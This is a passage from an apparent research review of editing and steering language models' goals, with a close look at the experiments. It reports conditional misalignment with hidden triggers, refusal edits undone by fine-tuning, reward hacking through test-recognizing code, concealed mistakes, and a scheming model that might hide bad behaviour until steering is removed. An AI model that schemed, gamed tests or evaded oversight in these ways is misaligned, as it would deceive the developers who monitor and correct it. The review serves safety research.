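An edited model that behaves well may have lost the bad disposition, or it may only have stopped showing it in the situations researchers tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated how misleading standard tests can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in its training data, the rate rose to 22.3%.

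The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make one in the maritime industry. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

Ordinary corrective training left a smaller problem of the same kind. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions, but with the coding format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. These were training methods rather than direct edits, but someone testing an edit faces the same problem, so the tests should include prompts that share the format, vocabulary or subject of whatever produced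 the disposition. That is feasible for a model organism, but if a goal arose during ordinary training, the editor may not know which examples produced it.

Further training is another useful test, since developers and users often fine-tune a model after its release. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They found the direction *d* that represents refusal in five models and removed it from each matrix *W* that writes into the main stream of activations:

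*W′ = W − ddᵀW*

The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning the models on a general dataset, in which only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, then raised the rate to 61%. On average, this training undid 69% of the edit's effect on behavior but only about 0.4% of the edit itself, because the models had learned another way to refuse. Someone who inspected the weights would have found the edit almost intact and might have wrongly concluded that it was still working.

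The result depended on the training. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, with a weaker signal in favor of refusing, undid only 2% of the effect. An edit that shortened the models' answers also survived the general fine-tuning better, keeping 73% of its effect on average. Edits can therefore last when later training doesn't push against them, but training would push against an edit that removed a goal that helps a system score well.

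Preventive measures can fail in the same way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes a model during fine-tuning for using internal features linked to misalignment. The method suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment came back with more training. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model eliminated it, so the model was probably using features in that layer that the penalty didn't cover. By contrast, Nadaf's complete removal of the persona from the activations remained effective through a second pass.

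A model may relearn a behavior after an edit, so the behavior's return doesn't prove that it survived the edit. A better test would give the same further training to the edited model and to a model that never had the behavior. If the edited model acquires the behavior much faster, something probably survived the edit.

Tests of capability need the same care. Jin and colleagues used ten short capability tests to decide which components to reopen. After they removed refusal from Qwen, the model passed all ten, but its IFEval score fell by 23 points. Because the tests had guided the edit, passing them was weak evidence that the model's skills were intact. Fu and colleagues scored SCALPEL on held-out examples, but they had tuned its settings on the same 24 kinds of task, so other skills could have declined without affecting the score. For an edit meant to remove malice, the tests should also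 include skills that require understanding malicious people, since those skills suffered when Nadaf blocked the write core.

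## Steering with a fixed vector at run time

Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights by adding a fixed vector to its activations whenever it runs. They don't need to know where the model stores a goal, and they can undo the change by removing the vector. However, the old disposition stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the vector gets the old behavior back.

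### Building a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from examples of the tendency that developers want to change. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to seven tendencies in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of these tendencies bear directly on goals: corrigibility and survival instinct (favoring the model's own continued operation). The procedure has four steps:

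1. Write pairs of examples that contain the same question with opposite answers. For corrigibility, one answer accepts shutdown and the other resists it. Raj used 204 pairs for corrigibility and 572 for survival instinct.
2. Run the model on both versions, record its activations at the answer, subtract one set from the other, and average the differences over all *N* pairs:

   *v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)*

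Anything the two versions share, such as the topic, cancels out. Averaging weakens differences found in only one pair.
3. Choose a layer. Raj tested steering in both directions at every layer, then searched the nine layers around the best one. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.
4. Choose a coefficient *α*, and add *αv* to the activations at that layer for every token of the answer. A positive coefficient strengthens the tendency and a negative one weakens it.

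The last step is the same operation that changed squares on Othello-GPT's board. Steering avoids permanent damage because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it doesn't avoid entanglement, since later layers still use the same directions for many purposes.

### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how far steering spreads beyond its target. They built a vector for each of 67 behaviors, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, in three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The researchers used each of these vectors at five strengths to generate answers to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. They recorded the slope of each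 score against steering strength in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behavior steered. The median significant effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. The effects were very uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviors, but steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine. A single pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, but roughly half of the significant effects stayed much the same after the researchers removed it.

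Many effects were asymmetric. When two behaviors each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

This undermines a common safety check, computing the cosine similarity between two vectors, which measures how closely they point the same way. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict a difference between A's effect on B and B's effect on A. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal, so a developer can't assume that a vector is safe because it is nearly perpendicular to that direction. Similarly, in Raj's 1,176 measurements on the seven tendencies, cosine similarity weakly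 predicted whether a side effect would be positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.29) but barely predicted its size (0.04).

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating what happens to the vector on its way through the network. Using only text from the unsteered model, they fitted a matrix *W* that predicts the activations four or five layers later from those at the steering layer. They also trained a linear probe *rⱼ* to recognize each behavior at the later layer. The forecast effect of steering along *vᵢ* on behavior *j* is

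*rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)*

For the largest tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast was less useful for finding the largest effects, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behavior changes under any steering. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. The scores are also uncertain, since blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviors.

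### Steering compared with prompting

A developer could also just tell the model how to behave. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included this option among the 23 methods they compared in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using a set of 15 measures called SteerScope. Nineteen of the methods change activations, and the other four use prompts or further training. They tried to make two Gemma-2 models express up to 500 concepts, then checked for damage to fluency, knowledge, math, safety and other qualities.

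No activation method in either model expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompting method without also causing more side effects on average. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. Expression and relevance to the user's request are each scored from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in expression, English | Gain in expression, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
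|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the simple construction that Raj used. Its intended effect was just as strong in the other languages, but the damage more than doubled. A developer who tested it only in English would have badly underestimated the damage. A-PSR, which learns its directions through training and adjusts the steering at each token, had a much stronger effect than prompting but reduced relevance in English about four times as much.

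These results favor prompting when a model follows instructions. But a model with a lasting goal of its own might follow a prompt only as far as that suits its goal. A steering vector doesn't depend on the model being willing to follow instructions, so it could be worth using there despite its drawbacks. SteerScope doesn't show whether it is, because its models had no known reason to work against the prompt.

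### How much steering a model can take

Stronger steering usually does more damage. Raj uses the term "behavior–capability frontier" for the largest effect developers can get for a given loss of capability. For each of 56 combinations of model, tendency and direction of steering, Raj looked for the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks (general knowledge, science and common sense) within a set limit. Raj then tested that coefficient, unchanged, on new questions. It passed if the effect was still statistically clear and the losses, allowing for sampling error, were still within the limit.

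| Allowed loss in accuracy | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The first survival rate leaves out the 32 combinations for which Raj found no setting worth testing. If they count as failures, steering worked within the one-point limit in only 16% of cases. Some of those failures may be due to the small number of questions, since about 1,500 per benchmark makes a one-point loss hard to rule out. On new questions, the effects on behavior persisted much more often than the damage stayed within the limits. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still had a clear effect.

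The effects were modest, though. Across all the settings Raj selected, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average when the model chose between two answers. Vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model's activations.

Performance fell more on skills outside the three benchmarks. With settings chosen for the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the limit. However, that test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Changing a model's weights carries the same risk if the editor protects only the skills on a list.

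Raj tested corrigibility and survival instinct only with multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote freely, steering had mixed effects on other tendencies. It moved sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) up and down as intended, but it could only reduce refusals, not increase them, and hallucination increased whether the coefficient was positive or negative. A vector that makes a model choose the corrigible answer may therefore not make it behave corrigibly when it writes its own answer.

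### Keeping activations in familiar territory

A strong steering vector may damage capabilities by moving activations outside the region that the later layers learned to handle during training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering this way, with capability decaying as activations move further from that region. If this explanation is right, a repair would have to move activations far enough to change the behavior while otherwise disturbing them as little as possible.

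Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. They scale the original activations *h* to length one, and look for new activations *x* that minimize

*(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)*

subject to two conditions. The new activations must also have length one, and they must have a chosen amount of overlap with the steering direction. The matrix *Σ* is the second moment of the model's activations on reference text, which records how strongly the model uses each direction and which directions it uses together. Moving along a heavily used direction therefore costs more, as it does in ROME.

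Nguyen and colleagues tested their method, COAST, by steering four models to comply with harmful requests. At the same rate of compliance, COAST kept benchmark accuracy up to 20 points higher than simply adding a vector did. But most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activations at their original length. Compared with a simpler method that also preserves length but ignores *Σ*, COAST changed average accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every model, though it did consistently better on math, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The benefit of the weighting is therefore small, but COAST slowed the models by at most 4%.

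*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes a related fix. The method measures how sharply the model's behavior responds to changes in the steering vector, then removes the vector's components in the most sensitive directions.

### Protecting the model's attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced some of the damage to a specific mechanism. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing a query *q* from the current token with a key *kⱼ* from each earlier one. The score for token *j* is *q·kⱼ/√d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Some methods steer by adding a vector *λr* to the query. This changes the difference between the scores of any two tokens *a* and *b* by

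*λ r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d*

so the head shifts its attention from one to the other. On ordinary tasks, with about 250 tokens of text, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often drew attention away from these important tokens. When Luo and colleagues steered a model toward power-seeking and gave it a math problem, it complained that the price of the pizza was missing, although the price was in the prompt.

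They first tried to stop steering from moving attention at all. This protected the model's skills but removed most of the steering effect, even when they deleted only the directions responsible for 20% of the variation in the keys, because steering through queries works by moving attention. Their method, SKOP, instead finds the main differences between the keys of important tokens and those of the rest, and deletes only the parts of the steering vector that lie along these differences. It does this in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most.

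The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored free-form answers from 1 to 4 for each tendency, and the accuracy figures are averages over all the tendencies the researchers steered.

| | Corrigibility | Power-seeking | Science questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 1.83 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary query steering | 3.22 | 2.55 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
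| SKOP | 3.19 | 2.51 | 65.0% | 66.6% |

Across their tests, SKOP reduced the loss of capability by a factor of five to seven and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. These gains are much larger than COAST's over its closest rival, and they include an increase in corrigibility in answers the model wrote itself. Much of the overlap between steering and skills was therefore avoidable. However, SKOP works only for steering through queries. A vector added to the main stream of activations, as in Raj's experiments, also changes keys and everything else in later layers, and Luo and colleagues have not yet extended SKOP to that case.

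### Steering that makes a model misaligned

Steering can also make a model's dispositions worse. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, the training that originally revealed emergent misalignment. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. Adding these averages to the original model's activations made it give coherent, harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and it did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice also increased harmful answers. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then shrank as the answers became incoherent.

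This is less alarming for ordinary steering, because Cao and colleagues took their vectors from a model that bad training had already changed. The benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, which the original model almost always refused, so the vectors may have weakened its refusals without giving it a malicious character. There is other evidence for the broader effect, though. According to Cao and colleagues, Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan found in 2025 that vectors for writing vulnerable code could also produce harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

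Vectors with harmless purposes can reduce safety too. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which vectors meant to stop needless refusals, or to make a model answer in a fixed data format, made the model easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring its safety training). A developer who steers a model toward a better goal should therefore retest whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Models that recover from steering

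Large models sometimes return to the topic while they are still being steered away from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward something unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B, asked about probability and steered toward body positions, began by writing about standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation while still being steered. It corrected itself like this in 3.8% of its steered answers, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Adding an instruction to watch for going off topic raised the larger model's rate to 14.8%.

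The model seems to detect the problem mostly from the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and it succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The improvement after a correction is harder to explain. The steered model's writing scored 54.5 for relevance after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long piece of on-topic text, and 8.7 with neither to continue from. The on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

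For goal control, this means a model may return to what it was doing even while the steering vector is still applied. The task came from the prompt and the vectors were irrelevant to it, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would resist being steered away from a lasting goal. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward honesty or other safety-related traits, where resistance would matter most.

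Detecting a steering vector is a different ability from resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and what concept it represented. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, named the concept 71.2% of the time, and raised no false alarms. Before this training, none of the models detected more than about 8%. The trained models detected only vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in their training.

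The training made the models easier to steer. In the five that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions, vectors for wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. This was partly because strong steering tended to make the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A scheming model's ability to detect steering could still be a problem, because the model could behave well while it recognized the steering and wait for a session without it.

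### Whether a constant push can control a goal

A steering vector can redirect an agent over a long task only if its effect lasts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a model soon turns the vector's effect into an internal change that no longer needs the vector. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed. In all 14 cases, which involved simple word tasks, the effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. Even within a single pass, the model had not adopted a new aim that persisted without the vector.

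Adding the vector repeatedly can make up for this. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model to express less doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. This removed at least 99% of the detected doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph, without fading. Steering at every token is riskier. The same paper cites work in which it made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

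Steering can weaken as inputs get longer. Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a hidden fact. With ordinary query steering, the model complied 88.5% of the time when the text was about 1,000 tokens long, but only 36.4% of the time at 16,000. With SKOP, compliance fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%. Quotation marks are a trivial target, but an agent working for days would build up far more text, and steering toward a better goal might weaken in the same way.

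Some evidence suggests that steering can affect a whole course of action. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steered a language-model agent during tasks with many steps. In one example, the agent took 33 steps without steering and fewer with a vector that encouraged early planning. The steering changed how the agent carried out its assigned task, but none of these experiments gave an agent a lasting goal and tested whether a vector could make it pursue a different one.

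Whether a fixed vector could give an agent a new goal probably depends on how the agent stores its goal. Pursuing a goal calls for different actions in different situations, but a fixed vector adds the same numbers every time. If the agent has a goal slot, the vector could change what is in the slot, and the agent's planning could work out the right action in each case. In a messy agent, the vector would strengthen some heuristics and weaken others, and the agent might not end up pursuing the new goal. Fixed steering therefore works best under the same conditions as goal editing. Otherwise, the vector may fail in new situations. For example, the maze agent's cheese vector carried over to a new maze only when the cheese was near its position in the old one.

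A vector is even less likely to install a goal the model never represented. A vector made from contrasting examples is an average of differences between activations the model already produces. If the model doesn't distinguish the new goal from other things, the examples won't produce a consistent difference. Developers could instead train a vector directly, but adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing the constant term of one layer, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers would still need the ability to pursue the goal. Vectors can fail even for familiar behaviors. Ong and colleagues found that in each model, 15 to 20 of their 67 vectors didn't reliably change the behavior they targeted.

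Combining vectors could in principle express a more complex goal. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, applying up to four at once, and found that the text became less coherent and showed the intended traits less as more vectors were combined. Vectors built from prompts about style also lost much of their effect when the model summarized text or wrote emails.

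*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering fails on many prompts partly because different prompts need pushes of different strengths. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model accepts shutdown whenever some internal score is above zero, and that the score is −1 in one situation, −6 in another and +2 in a third. A push of 2 corrects only the first situation. A push of 7 corrects the first two, but it also applies in the third, where it isn't needed and can only cause side effects.

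## Intervening when an internal signal calls for it

A gated intervention first checks an internal score and changes the activations only if the score is too low. In the made-up shutdown example, it would not change the score of +2. Gating leaves most of the model's computation unchanged, but developers need a reliable signal that something is going wrong.

### Ways to make a correction conditional

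The simplest version puts a probe in front of a steering vector. If *p(h)* is the probe's output for the activations *h*, and *θ* is a threshold, the rule is

*h′ = h + αv* if *p(h) > θ*, and *h′ = h* otherwise

The probe and the vector can use different directions. They can also act on different parts of the text. For example, a probe can read the prompt and switch the vector on for the whole answer.

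Capping uses one direction for both jobs. If *v* has length one, *v·h* is the activations' position along it, and this rule stops the position from falling below a floor *τ*:

*h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v*

The correction equals the shortfall and changes only the component along *v*. A similar rule stops that component from rising above a ceiling, and researchers call both rules capping.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, propose two variants that act only below a boundary *m*. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activations to a fixed target. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves them by *2α(m − v·h)*, which at *α* = 1 reflects them to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. The table applies some of these rules to the three shutdown scores, with the boundary at zero:

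| Method | Score −1 becomes | Score −6 becomes | Score +2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 7 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Gated push of 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Floor at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mirror | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Developers can also let training find the condition. A learned low-rank edit has the form

*h′ = h + (b·h)a*

or adds up a few such terms. Training chooses the direction *a* of the push and the direction *b* that sets its strength. There is no threshold, so the edit rarely switches off completely, and it pushes backwards when *b·h* is negative.

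A rank-one change to the weights works in the same way, since the size of its effect depends on how much the input overlaps with a stored pattern. Gated steering and weight editing are therefore more similar than they look. For example, GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's math by rewriting some of its weights without training it. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that this edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Training the vector that sets the strength improved the results further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an ordinary neuron as a steering vector gated by context.

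### What acting rarely saves

Suppose adding a steering vector lowers accuracy by 20 points on any input. If a gate adds the vector on only 2% of ordinary inputs, instead of all of them, average accuracy falls by just 0.4 points. Accuracy on those 2% still falls by 20 points, because gating doesn't make the vector's direction any less entangled with the model's skills.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to prefer capping. Capping usually pushes the activations less, and it confines them to a narrower range, so developers have less to check.

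Benchmarks can easily miss the damage that remains. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defense against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's tool results. It changes activations only for the text of those results. Standard benchmarks contain no tool results, so the model runs on them unmodified, and the paper omits them for that reason. However, unchanged performance on those benchmarks doesn't guarantee that the agent still reasons well about tool results.

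Gating is therefore best suited to failures that are rare and easy to recognize. If a bad goal influenced an agent's planning at every step, the gate would have to fire at every step, and gating would have no advantage over intervening constantly.

### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, built a gate from two probes. Their agent saw a short request, such as one to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. It had to act on one item or ask a question. Each request appeared with two different workspaces, one that made it clear and one that made it ambiguous. Four model families asked a needless question in 84% to 90% of the clear cases, and Phi-4 did so in 36%. A rule with access to the correct answer labeled these errors in place of a human supervisor, and two human annotators mostly agreed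 with its labels.

The researchers could use only five of 13 candidate families, because they needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. Most of the rest did only one of these.

They trained linear probes on the activations just before each answer. An asking probe predicted whether the model would ask a question, and an ambiguity probe read whether the request was ambiguous. They then moved the activations along the asking probe's direction, either to the average for cases in which the model acted (the mild push) or well past it (the full push). The table shows how many needless questions became actions in held-out cases:

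| Model | Full push | Mild push | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 24 |

Random directions at the same layers changed none of the decisions. However, the researchers tested them only with the mild procedure, which barely moves activations along a random direction, so a large push in some other direction might also work. The most effective layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, so developers would have to find it separately for each model.

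Models in four families asked needless questions about requests they had correctly read as clear. The ambiguity probe placed these requests on the clear side nearly as firmly as the requests the models acted on. Zavattari and colleagues also tested whether this reading affected the decision to ask in Qwen2.5 and gemma. Pushing it further toward "clear" removed one question out of 150, and pushing it toward "ambiguous" caused one new question in 25 cases. The activations contained the correct information, but the decision did not depend on it. In Phi-4, by contrast, needless questions came with readings much closer to the boundary, so better detection of ambiguity might help it. Better detection would be less useful in the other four families, which already recognize such requests as clear.

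The gate triggers the intervention when the asking probe predicts that the model will ask a question and the ambiguity probe classifies the request as clear. This uses the model's internal information about ambiguity, even though the model's own decision about whether to ask does not.

Zavattari and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen2.5 with 200 new scenarios in each of three runs. A simulated overseer watched some of the *N* scenarios and stepped in when it saw an error. Its burden was

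*B = (W + 2I)/N*

where *W* is the number of scenarios it watched and *I* the number of times it stepped in. Gated steering reduced this burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. An instruction in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased it by 20%, 1% and 11%. Counting errors that the overseer didn't watch, gated steering cut failures by 74% to 83%.

The side effects were small. The agent asked two to four fewer legitimate questions out of about 93, and acted on a guess slightly more often when a request was ambiguous. The burden gives a wrong guess no more weight than a needless question, although a wrong guess could do more harm. Scores on a capability test did not change, but the test had only 12 items.

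With gemma, the researchers also tried a different direction with the same gate, taken from the contrast between prompts to always ask and prompts to never ask. It reduced the burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the asking probe's direction. They concluded that the gate makes the intervention selective, and that developers should try several directions for the push.

The Gemma results also show that a gate does not remove entanglement. The direction for asking overlapped heavily with the direction for reply style. When the researchers broke the activations into simpler features, changing those linked only to asking altered none of 78 decisions. Changing the ten features that best predicted asking altered seven decisions and also shifted the reply style the most.

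### Moving the correction into the weights

A gate has to run alongside the model, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried training the correction into the weights with low-rank updates. A local edit changed only the layers around the most effective one, while a full edit used the same data to change every layer. To pass, an edit had to halve both the overseer's interventions and its burden, while losing no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a 50-item capability test.

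| Model | Local edit: runs passed | Full edit: runs passed | Main problem with the local edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Never asked |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Burden often fell too little |

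In Qwen2.5, the local edit cut the burden by 84% to 86% and left less of it than the gate did on the same scenarios (0.225 against 0.385). The full edit made the Qwen2.5 agent ask 11 to 14 fewer legitimate questions and repeat questions the user had already answered. In the other model families, however, the full edit was usually the better choice.

A narrow edit may lack the capacity to teach a model when a correction applies. The model could not learn the corrections at all when the edit covered three of Gemma's 26 layers, and it learned never to ask for clarification when the edit covered 8 to 12. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the edit covered 18 layers. A run-time gate avoids this problem because developers specify separately when the correction applies.

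Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict where local edits would work, and recorded each prediction before seeing the result. Their overlap rule predicted that an edit would work when the directions for asking and reply style were nearly perpendicular, as they were in Qwen2.5 (cosine similarity 0.12) but not in gemma (0.52). Contrary to this rule, the local edit failed in OLMo-3, where the similarity was only 0.07. They then proposed a depth rule, theorizing that when the effective layer is near the middle of the network, too many later layers can undo the edit.

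For Phi-4, the overlap rule predicted that the local edit would pass, while the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, the edit kept enough of them but cut the burden by only 28%, so both rules were wrong. The researchers had planned to limit how many rules they tried, and did not propose a third.

This is discouraging for goal editing because even after the researchers found a layer where they could control the behavior, they could not predict whether editing the weights there would work. But the evidence comes from a single habit in small models, and a lasting goal might behave differently.

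### Restoring honesty in a larger model

A conditional method can do more damage than a constant one if it intervenes too often. Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its mistakes, then steered it toward honesty. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers and used its boundary as the threshold for StTP and StMP. Another language model scored honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 93 when it was instructed to be honest and not steered.

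| Method | Honesty despite the instructions | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% |
| Constant vector | 75 | About 69% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% |

StTP lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, more than the constant vector did, because many tokens in ordinary questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. The classifier had learned only from answers about the model's own mistakes, so its training didn't determine where a chemistry question should fall. StMP used the same boundary but lowered the score by only about 3 points, since it barely moves tokens just below the boundary. It also restored less honesty, which may explain part of the smaller drop. When the steering target was compassion instead, StMP lowered the score by almost nothing and StTP lowered it by 4 points.

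The honesty direction also worked in a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors have to lie to win. Steering the impostors toward honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with StTP and to 20% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute these drops to honesty rather than weaker play, but StTP also lowered MMLU scores, which makes that explanation doubtful for its larger drop.

StTP was also used to steer a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. It raised the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4%, higher than before that training. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2%, so the correction fixed the disposition it measured but left much of the other misalignment.

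### Reducing reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. Meek and colleagues studied it in Qwen3.5-27B, using long coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They found a hacking direction by comparing reasoning in which the model decided to cheat with reasoning in which it declined. Each setting had 60 runs on the faulty tasks and 60 on the original, solvable versions.

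| Intervention | Runs with hacking | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Moderate cap on the hacking direction | 3% | 77% |
| Stricter cap | 0% | 72% |
| Constant push away from hacking | 0% | 77% |
| Constant push with a trained vector | 0% | 82% |
| Rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Capping nearly eliminated hacking with little or no measurable loss in performance, but constant pushes did just as well, so this experiment gives no evidence that a gate was necessary. With so few runs, differences of a few points in the share of tasks solved aren't very meaningful.

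The written rules were almost as effective until the researchers added one sentence from the user telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests. That sentence undid most of the benefit. The researchers argue that steering is more robust, but they report no steered runs with the same sentence, so the comparison is incomplete.

### Capping along the Assistant axis

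The best-known use of capping keeps a chatbot in its usual persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the models' normal answers. The result, the Assistant axis, measures how close a model is to its usual helpful persona.

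In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B told a user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusions.

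Lu and colleagues capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, because capping one layer had little useful effect. This reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

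The floor is the 25th percentile of positions across normal and role-playing answers, which is about the average for normal ones, so the cap probably makes small corrections in many conversations where nothing is wrong. It does little harm, seemingly as much because its corrections are small as because they are rare.

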